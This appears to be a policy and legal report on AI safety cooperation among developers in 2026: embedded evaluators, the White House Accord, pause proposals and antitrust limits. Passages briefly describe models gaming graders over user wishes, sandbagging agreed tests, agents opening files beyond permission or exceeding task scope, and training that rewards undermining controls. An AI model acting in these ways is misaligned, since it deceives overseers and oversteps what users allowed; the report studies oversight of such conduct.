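Depending on the project, the evaluators can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some.

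Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to place six people from Apollo inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards a model for undermining controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it does so when OpenAI uses it internally, and whether its reasoning would reveal the behaviour. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, are especially useful for the first question. Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that, as training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over what the user asked for. An evaluator with only the finished model might see this tendency but couldn't tell when it began or which part of the training caused it.

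#### How much the evaluators can see

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might mention a problem that never reaches a formal report.

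Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI, and may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because it would be technically difficult to provide, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable but hard for Apollo to check, because a company can usually find a security or commercial reason to keep an embarrassing document secret.

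An evaluator's chance of finding a problem depends on how many projects it examines and who picks them. Suppose a company uses a model in 40 internal projects and the model misbehaves in two of them. An evaluator who picks 10 projects at random has a 44 per cent chance of including at least one of the two, and one who picks 20 has a 76 per cent chance. If the company picks the projects, the chance could be zero. This could happen even if the company is honest, because it may offer its best-documented projects, which are probably also its best-supervised.

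OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to give the evaluators a larger role over time. It also said they can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of partners, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. This seems right, because a staff researcher who could speak only to approved colleagues for four months would not have an ordinary employee's view of the company.

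Apollo has kept the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers tell whether it found no wrongdoing by a model or was unable to check. Apollo can also publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence Apollo releases, so other researchers may have to take some conclusions on trust.

In early November, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. The report worried people who fear that AI could soon build stronger AI without human help, and some of them called for new regulation. A company embarrassed by such a report may be tempted to give evaluators less access in its next agreement, which is a good reason for a common standard on access.

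### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. The one-page text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates, CNA reported.

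| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
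| Outside auditor or evaluator | Let an independent organisation assess whether the controls work | Hire it by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes the problems | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the accord, so it does not require them to join the signatories' regular meetings on safety standards.

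Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* noted that it imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Six companies could hire six auditors who each test different things, and nobody could compare the results. SAFA's planned standards and certificates could solve that problem, but they won't be ready when the auditors start work. Each company's own minimum standards are due a month after it has to hire its auditor, so some auditors may start before they know which standards to apply.

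OpenAI has said that its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, but they only partly overlap with what the accord requires. The accord's auditor has to judge whether a company's controls work, while much of the research at OpenAI is about how its models behave. METR's study of whether OpenAI's systems can recognise dangerous behaviour comes closest to an audit of controls, but in November OpenAI and METR were still discussing its scope.

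The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, might be able to punish a company for breaking a public commitment, even a voluntary one. The threat is realistic because the FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contained their agents and what they disclosed. But the accord is loosely worded and full of the word "should", so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise by hiring a friendly auditor to ask easy questions. The threat is probably most useful against a company that hires no auditor or lies about what the auditor found.

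The signatories acknowledged that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. Lawmakers may copy what the companies do now, so the December and January dates matter beyond this first round.

### Early warnings and shutdown

The ten companies that signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026 promised to shut down their systems when things go wrong. They also promised to allow some independent testing, provide early warnings, disclose their models' abilities and risks, and adopt common technical standards, according to BetaKit. The governments of Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed.

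A promise to shut down needs a trigger and someone who decides when to use it. Suppose 10,000 businesses use an AI agent for customer service, and at 12 of them it opens files that it has no permission to read. Its developer could disconnect the 12, stop the agent everywhere, or withdraw every product that uses the same model. Stopping the agent everywhere would needlessly harm 9,988 customers if the cause is an unusual setting at the 12 businesses, but disconnecting only the 12 would leave the others at risk if the cause is in the model. The developer won't know the cause in the first few hours, when a shutdown would do the most good, and it will lose money if it shuts down more than it needs to.

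Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which events require them to act. For example, they could promise to suspend any agent that gains access to an outsider's computers until they know how it happened. An embedded evaluator could report whether they kept that promise. Without such rules, each company decides for itself what counts as a system going wrong.

A developer also can't shut down models running on computers that neither it nor its customers control. Mistral lets anyone download some of its models and can't switch off copies on other people's machines, so the useful time to stop those models is before release.

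Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed the Paris call. Google and Meta can still exchange confidential warnings with OpenAI and Anthropic through the Frontier Model Forum. Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, have signed the call but are not members of the Forum, so they might never receive a warning that Google sends to other members, even if their models had the same weakness.

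The Paris call is still open to more signatures. Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, also wants the group's leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. That could bring in the American and Chinese governments, but even if Britain succeeds, the agreement is almost a year away.

### Limits on pace

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 charter, which commits it to help, rather than race, a safety-conscious rival that is close to building human-level AI. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and had reached that point.

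The promise assumes one clear leader, so it gives little guidance when several companies are only months apart, as they are now, and each can believe it is the most careful. It would also let one project go ahead at full speed with its competitors' help, which would end the race but might not give anyone more time to make the technology safe.

Under a pacing agreement, all developers would slow down or stay below some limit until they met safety conditions. Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: embedded evaluators at each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and has offered to pause if other developers verifiably do the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called for common limits.

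Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific. A slowdown would probably reduce sales at Huang's company, which sells the chips that most AI developers train on. But AI developers that warn of extreme dangers also benefit if people conclude that their products are extremely powerful.

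#### Why a promise to pause needs verification

When two companies each offer to pause if the other does, neither has to go first as long as they can agree on a date and verify that the other has paused. The risk to an honest company then depends on how quickly it can detect cheating. If it takes three months to find out that a rival is still training a stronger model, the honest company could fall three months behind, plus whatever the rival gains from the head start. If an outside evaluator working at the rival could raise the alarm within a week, that risk would be much smaller and the offer to pause easier to accept.

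The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would be useful even if nobody slowed down, because they can find problems that a company has missed. Once every leading developer has them, the companies can also use them to check that everyone is keeping to a limit on pace. OpenAI's current agreements would not be enough for this, since an evaluator who sees only approved models could miss a secret one.

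The companies would also have to choose what to limit. The table lists four options and a way a company might get round each.

| What the companies could limit | What an evaluator would check | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Records of training runs, use of chips and electricity | Find training methods that need less power |
| A model's abilities | Results on agreed tests | Prepare the model to do badly on those tests, or leave a stronger one untested |
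| Release of stronger models | What is on sale | Go on using the stronger model internally |
| Use of AI to develop AI | Records of what agents do in research | Describe the work as ordinary programming |

A limit on computing power is the easiest to check, but it weakens as training methods improve. Suppose a company may use 100 units of computing power per training run, and better methods halve the power needed for a given result every year. After three years, 100 units would achieve what took 800 at the start, so the companies would have to lower the limit to 12.5 units to hold abilities steady. They would need to keep renegotiating the limit or tie it to test results instead.

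Limiting releases would protect the public from a model that isn't ready but would do little about an accident inside a company, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A company can hold back a product by itself, as OpenAI did in September when it decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. But cancelling one release is a much smaller sacrifice than a general slowdown, and customers tired of waiting can go to a competitor.

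If foreign models trail American ones by only four to six months, as Meserole estimated, a longer pause by American companies alone could also let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei's third step, global cooperation, addresses that risk. He has also pushed for tighter export controls on the technology that China needs to make or buy advanced chips. Such controls might preserve the lead that would let American companies pause without being overtaken, but they could also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate on a pause.

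By early December the companies had not announced an agreement on pace, and it's uncertain whether competitors could lawfully make one. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all spoken in favour of slowing down, but the accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September covered controls and audits.

### Self-policing and the companies left out

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has criticised it too. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the White House Accord "a recipe for disaster". In the companies' defence, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the White House told them to reach agreement without it. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have kept asking for stricter rules.

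That reply explains why the government isn't involved, but it doesn't strengthen the substitute. The accord requires less than several of its signatories had publicly asked for, as AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argued in the autumn. *Incumbent Advantage* also criticized the accord for having no deadlines, a gap the December dates have since closed.

A harder objection is about who the rules would favour. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs safeguards and said the dispute was over who writes them and who gets to take part. His company later signed the Paris call, which suggests that he does support safeguards.

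Audits cost a large company little relative to its revenue. If complying with a set of rules cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion and 40 per cent for one with revenue of $50 million. The large companies also already have the safety teams and board committees, so if lawmakers copied the accord, its signatories would comply immediately and smaller rivals would have to catch up. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has likewise described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

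Supporters of the accord reply that it is flexible. The Cato Institute likes that companies can pick any auditor, with no government licence required. This avoids one barrier to entry, but it also lets a company choose a lax auditor. SAFA's certificates would make that more difficult, but they would also bring back licensing, under the control of the large companies. A sensible compromise would be to have people from outside the industry decide who gets certified.

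Rules that start at a capability threshold would also protect small developers, because a start-up whose models can't help anyone make a weapon would not need an audit. SAFA's planners intend to set benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. They don't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download, in the first round. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

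A standard that leaves out open-model developers protects the public less, because an attacker can turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. When an open model does reach the threshold, its developer would also have to follow rules written by competitors with closed models. Some might be impossible to follow, such as a duty to monitor every user. The planners haven't decided who can join SAFA, so they could still give open-model developers a say before they write the standards.

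| Company | Planning SAFA | Signed the White House Accord | Signed the Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes |

Meta's absence from SAFA matters less for audits than for standards, because Meta has promised under the accord to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. That auditor will have to work without SAFA's guidance, as will the other companies' auditors until SAFA exists. Meta also runs its own tests and can adopt any standard SAFA publishes. The absence of open-model developers matters more, because none of the smaller ones signed the accord and many are in China, where an American standards body would have little influence.

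## What does antitrust law allow competitors to share or agree?

US antitrust law generally allows rival AI companies to warn each other about jailbreaks and develop tests together. An agreement to slow development is much harder to defend, because courts might treat it like a cartel's agreement to cut production. The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains the people who sign it, so the Supreme Court applies the rule only to unreasonable restraints.

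A court asks whether the companies made an agreement and whether it is a type that is always illegal. If it isn't, the court asks whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

### What counts as an agreement

Companies can make an agreement without signing anything. According to Felstead, prosecutors look for an understanding between competitors, and that understanding is itself the offence, even if nobody has acted on it. A company that decides alone does not break Section 1, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. Anthropic could therefore decide alone to keep Mythos from the public, and OpenAI could decide alone to hold back its next Astra model, without violating Section 1.

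Public promises are harder to classify. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (xAI), and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed an essay Amodei had published that day. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their argument that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

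The subscribers will have to show that the companies made a commitment to one another. Praise for an essay is weak evidence of that, particularly if nobody named a date or a limit. Matching promises are stronger evidence, so a rival that accepted Anthropic's conditional offer to pause would come close to an agreement. Even an offer that nobody accepts can be legally risky. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from a Washington think tank, recommends using a separate law, the FTC Act, against anticompetitive invitations to collude.

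The companies face less antitrust risk when they ask the government for rules. US courts generally protect competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The subscribers don't object to such requests, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### What is illegal outright

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Judges have seen enough of these agreements to presume that they do harm. The presumption saves a long inquiry in each case, but it could also lead a court to condemn an unusual agreement that does some good.

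Felstead warns that courts could treat some agreements between AI companies as ordinary cartels, even if the companies have good intentions. For example, two companies might set a minimum price for their safest models, to fund more safety research. They might also agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work.

Courts make an exception when competitors need a restriction to offer a product at all. College football teams, for example, must agree on the size of the field and the number of players. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court therefore weighed the harms and benefits of the NCAA's limits on televised games instead of condemning them outright, though it still struck them down. AI companies would struggle to use this exception for an agreed slowdown, because they already sell their models without one.

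### The rule of reason

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. The party that sues has to show real harm, such as higher prices or worse products. The companies then explain how the agreement helps competition. If they succeed, the party that sued can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

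Suppose three AI companies set up a joint laboratory to test whether their models help people make biological weapons, and promise not to use any other laboratory. Sharing virologists gives each company better tests for less money. But the promise shuts out independent laboratories that might have found more problems. A court could well accept the joint laboratory but reject the exclusivity, because the laboratory would work without the promise.

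An agreement between small companies rarely does much harm, because customers can go elsewhere. ITIF considers harm highly unlikely if the companies together have less than 20 per cent of the market. The leading AI companies can't rely on this, since their combined share is presumably far higher.

The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, so a reassuring statement from a federal official gives companies only limited protection. Private parties who win usually receive three times their losses.

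### When exchanging information is itself suspect

Competitors can break the law by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price or a release date. If company A tells company B that its next model won't be ready until June, B can spend longer on its own model, and both may end up competing less.

According to ITIF, information is more competitively sensitive, and so riskier to share, if it is strategic rather than routine, recent rather than historical, and about one company rather than combined across several. The table applies these tests to four invented examples.

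| What A shares with its rivals | Strategic? | Recent? | About one company? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six FMF members' combined number of serious incidents last year | No | No | No | Very low |
| A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | No | Yes | Partly | Low |
| Test results that show what A's unreleased model can do | Partly | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| A's release date and computing budget for its next model | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |

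A jailbreak warning has to be recent to be useful, and it often concerns one company's product. It still carries little antitrust risk because a rival can't easily use it to predict the company's prices or plans. The risk rises if the warning includes unnecessary details. For example, company A might warn company B that the model it will launch on 3 March can find unknown flaws in web browsers, although B doesn't need to know the launch date.

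Until 2023, companies could rely on an official safe harbour for exchanging statistics. The agencies wrote it for healthcare, but other industries used it too. An outside body had to collect the figures, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, none could account for more than 25 per cent of any statistic, and it had to be impossible to work out an individual company's figures.

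This safe harbour would have suited an annual count of incidents better than warnings, since delaying a warning by three months would leave rivals exposed to a new jailbreak. Even a count could have fallen outside it. For example, if five companies pooled their figures for blocked requests and one of them accounted for 40 per cent of the total, that company's share would have been too large.

### From jailbreak warnings to an agreed slowdown

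#### Threat indicators and jailbreaks

Sharing warnings about attackers and jailbreaks carries the least antitrust risk, because it helps every company protect its product and leaves each free to decide what to sell and when.

The risk grows if the warnings include customer data. For example, the account details that companies compare to detect adversarial distillation can reveal who their customers are and what they buy. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing only signs of suspicious activity, preferably through an outside body. Each company should also decide for itself which accounts to block, because if all of them promised to block everyone on a shared list, they would be jointly refusing to serve those customers.

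#### Evaluation methods

Felstead thinks that rival companies are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by testing each other's models and sharing incident reports. Publishing a test lowers the antitrust risk further, because smaller competitors can use it too.

Access to unreleased models is riskier because a competitor that tests a model months before its launch can learn what it does well and roughly when it will go on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem in their 2025 cross-company evaluation by testing released models. To test unreleased ones, the companies could use an outside evaluator that reports only the safety findings, or limit access to a team that has no part in product decisions.

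#### Common standards and auditor certification

Courts usually accept common standards, which help customers compare products and let companies share the cost of writing rules. A standard becomes legally risky when the companies that write it use it to keep other companies out.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and narrowly won the vote. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from antitrust liability, even though the association's rules allowed them to sign up new members.

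SAFA, the planned standards body, could face similar accusations if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote standards that open-model developers couldn't meet. The risk would be greater if customers or insurers insisted on certificates from SAFA-approved auditors. It would be lower if outsiders had real votes, any qualified auditor could apply, and rejected applicants could appeal. SAFA's standards should also set the safety results a model must achieve rather than the way a company must build it. Companies should remain free to use stricter tests or other auditors.

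#### Joint refusal to supply

A concerted refusal to deal is an agreement between companies not to supply someone or buy from them. Singh warned that Project Glasswing could count as one, because its partners get a powerful model that their competitors can't use. Courts can treat some such refusals as illegal per se.

This seems hard to apply to Glasswing as Anthropic has described it, because Anthropic alone decides who joins. A company that chooses its own customers is in a much stronger legal position than a group of companies that chooses them together. The antitrust risk would rise sharply if Google could veto a rival browser maker's application, or if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to supply only a shared list of trusted customers.

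Companies could defend a joint restriction more easily if it covered only dangerous abilities and ended on a fixed date. They would also need clear rules for access, so that a small security firm could qualify on the same terms as a large one.

#### A common release threshold

Each company can set its own capability threshold in its frontier AI framework, but rivals raise an antitrust problem when they promise each other not to release a model above a common threshold.

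Holland & Knight, a US law firm, describes a possible agreement under which a model with a dangerous capability would need specific safety certificates before its developer went any further. Suppose companies A and B agree that any model that can break into more than 30 per cent of a set of test computers must wait for a certificate. A's model breaks into 35 per cent and B's into 25 per cent. A has to wait three months, while B can keep selling its weaker model without competition from A's.

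Companies that agree to withhold models that fail a shared safety threshold could argue that the agreement is a product safety standard, much like a rule for electrical wiring. That argument is stronger if an independent body sets the threshold for published safety reasons and each company can release its model as soon as it has fixed the problem. The companies would weaken it by choosing the threshold themselves after comparing their launch plans.

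The argument is weaker still if rivals must also stop developing similar models when one company's model fails a test, because the agreement then restricts models that may be safe as well as the one that failed.

#### An agreed slowdown

An agreement to slow down is the riskiest form of cooperation because its purpose is to limit what companies develop or sell. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that courts could treat a pause as an output restriction and condemn it per se. Felstead compares four designs from *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for developers to stop work on a type of model when one developer's model fails a safety test.

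| Design | What happens | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each company signs a contract with the same auditor and pauses if the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Substantial, but the companies have some argument for the rule of reason |
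| Pausing agreement | The companies promise each other to pause after a failed test | Considerable, with a danger that courts condemn it outright |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | None, because the companies are obeying the law |

Separate contracts with the same auditor don't remove the problem, because each company knows its rivals have made the same promise. But an independent auditor makes it less likely that the companies are using safety as an excuse to coordinate launches.

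Felstead points out that the terms that make a pause work also make it easier to prove that the companies had an agreement. Companies need to know what triggers the pause, how to check that everyone has stopped, and what happens to a company that cheats, and a plaintiff could use all of this as evidence. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but the companies couldn't rely on it.

The promise in OpenAI's charter has a similar weakness. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with a rival, but helping the rival would require an agreement between them, which would bring the promise within Section 1.

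Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down together with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise carries much less antitrust risk, but it also does much less to slow AI development. Companies can't avoid the risk of the first promise by describing it as the second, because a court would look at what they actually agreed.

### Can a safety purpose justify limiting output?

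The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineering association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor work that endangered the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so companies couldn't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

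Holland & Knight also cite *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. Better pay might have improved the defence their clients received, but the Court still found the boycott illegal per se.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different. An AI catastrophe could be far worse than a collapsed bridge, and most of its victims would have no dealings with the companies. A court might therefore be more lenient with a pause that only a failed safety test can trigger and that outsiders monitor. But the engineers also claimed to be protecting the public, so the case for leniency would have to rest on the scale of the danger or the lack of other protection. AI developers face few rules comparable to the building codes that engineers already had to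 follow.

The companies could also defend a short slowdown on grounds of competition rather than public safety. An accident could ruin the market for everyone, so the slowdown might leave customers with more and better products in the long run. If a slowdown would cost customers $5 billion and an accident would cost them $100 billion, the slowdown benefits them if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 5 percentage points. A court would consider this argument only if it did not apply the per se rule. The judge would then have to decide whether the reduction is 1 point or 20, and experts disagree by more than that.

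One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to letting agencies or courts make this trade-off, arguing that they lack the expertise and that companies in other industries could then ask them to weigh other social goals against competition. This is a good reason for any limit on AI development to come from Congress, but it doesn't help if Congress fails to act.

Safety is a much better defence when the restriction is a small part of a useful joint project. For example, companies that test each other's models can promise to keep the results secret, because they would otherwise be reluctant to hand over the models. El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026), a Mexican opinion article, similarly argues that sharing research, warnings and test methods should be lawful with some precautions, but that agreements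 to limit computing power, ban certain functions or delay releases raise difficulties.

### Existing protections and their limits

#### Joint research and standards

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint ventures that do research, test products or exchange research data. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the venture, people who successfully sue over it can recover only their actual losses. The companies in the earlier example would then owe $50 million instead of $150 million. If the companies win, they may also be able to recover their legal fees.

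Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests and technical benchmarks. However, the Act protects people who make or carry out a contract, so it may not cover informal cooperation. It also excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or supplies its products, so it does not cover most pauses.

Since 2004 the Act has also covered organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies that take part in them. SAFA might qualify if it opened its process to other developers and outside experts, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still need some other protection.

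#### Cyber threat sharing

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A Mondaq article calls the statement a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities. The statement describes only how the two agencies intend to enforce the law, and it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their models' abilities, release dates or pace of development.

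The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives much stronger protection because it is a law. Under it, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent an attack. This protects them against private lawsuits as well as federal ones.

The exemption covers threats to information systems. A warning about hackers trying to steal a model should fit easily, and so might one about a jailbreak that criminals use to break into computers. A warning about a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a biological virus fits poorly, because the main danger is to people's health. The companies therefore have a clearer legal right to share some of the warnings covered by the Frontier Model Forum's agreement than others.

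As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since passed short extensions. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. The House has included that extension in its annual defence bill, but in November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

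A short lapse in the law can do lasting damage to an information-sharing system. If a company's lawyers stop the exchange on 12 December, engineers may have to wait for new approval even after Congress renews it.

#### Business review letters

Companies can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. At best, the department will issue a business review letter saying that it does not currently intend to sue. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department quickly approved several joint efforts to supply medicine and protective equipment, so its procedure can work in an emergency.

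A letter would suit a project with clear limits. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, could submit the full text of its information-sharing agreement. The review of Glasswing that Singh proposed could examine how long partners have exclusive access. Companies would find it harder to get a useful letter about a slowdown whose terms keep changing as models improve.

The Justice Department relaunched its business review letter programme on 8 July 2026. Less than a month later, it withdrew a letter it had sent in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, treat the two events as showing both the value and the limits of such letters. A letter can still be useful, since this one stood for 39 years, but an AI company can't assume that a new administration will respect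 one. States and private parties can also ignore a letter, although judges may find the Justice Department's reasoning persuasive.

### The withdrawn collaboration guidelines

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how they judged joint projects. They withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. The agencies said the text had fallen behind court decisions and newer economic methods, did not deal with technologies such as AI, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes.

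The guidelines had two relevant safe harbours. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. The other covered research projects if at least three other independent groups could do similar research. The leading AI companies were unlikely to qualify for the first. A project with all six members of the Frontier Model Forum might not have qualified for the second either, at least if the agencies had doubts about counting Chinese developers, because there might not have been three comparable rivals outside it.

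The loss of the general explanation therefore matters more. The agencies had promised to apply the rule of reason to a restriction reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project, even one of a type that courts often condemn outright. A company's lawyers could use this to argue, for example, that an agreement to delay publishing a shared jailbreak was part of a legitimate safety project. Courts have similar rules, but lawyers now have to piece them together from individual cases and guess how the agencies would apply them.

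In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in November most of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety. In the meantime, cautious companies may avoid cooperation that is probably legal. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

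### European Union law

American AI companies also have to follow EU law if they have customers in Europe. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, much as Section 1 does, and fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover (Hua and Belfield, 2021). Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* examined 14 forms of AI cooperation and concluded that companies could avoid serious problems if they structured the cooperation carefully.

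Unlike the American per se rule, the exemption is open in principle to any type of agreement. In practice, a slowdown by all the leading companies would have trouble meeting the last two conditions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI slowdown would also limit how fast competitors improve, although it would be meant to make products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made them worse.

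### Safeguards that lawyers recommend

The lawyers on Mondaq advise companies to define the collaboration narrowly, limit the sensitive information they share, make their own decisions, set rules for who takes part, and check whether the project shuts anyone out. The table applies this advice to a jailbreak exchange and a common safety test.

| Safeguard | In a jailbreak exchange | In a common safety test |
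|---|---|---|
| A narrow written purpose | Share only what others need to find and fix the flaw | Measure one danger, such as help with biological weapons |
| No competitively sensitive information | Remove customer names and launch dates | Have an outside evaluator keep the scores of unreleased models |
| Independent decisions | Each company chooses its own repair | Each company decides whether to release its model |
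| Controls on who takes part | Send warnings to safety engineers, not sales staff | Keep product managers out of the working group |
| Fair access | Let other developers join if they can protect the information | Publish the test, or offer it to smaller companies on fair terms |

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already follows some of this advice by limiting what members share and how they use it. It is weakest on fair access, because it leaves out smaller developers and xAI.

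Companies should also watch what their staff write and say. If a product manager writes after a safety meeting that "everyone is waiting until March", a plaintiff could use the message as evidence of an agreement, even if the meeting was only about jailbreaks. It helps to have a lawyer at the meeting, a fixed agenda and accurate minutes.

Holland & Knight stress contacting the government early about any agreement that comes close to limiting output. They also warn of legal risks beyond antitrust, since a company that shares its methods could lose trade secrets or break export controls, and directors who agree to slow down may have to justify the lost revenue to shareholders.

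## Do AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety?

AI companies probably don't need an antitrust exemption for most of the safety cooperation they practise now, because existing law already allows it and a new law would mainly reassure their lawyers. They probably would need an exemption to agree on a slowdown. People often treat these as one question, partly because Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in the same essay in which he called for slower development.

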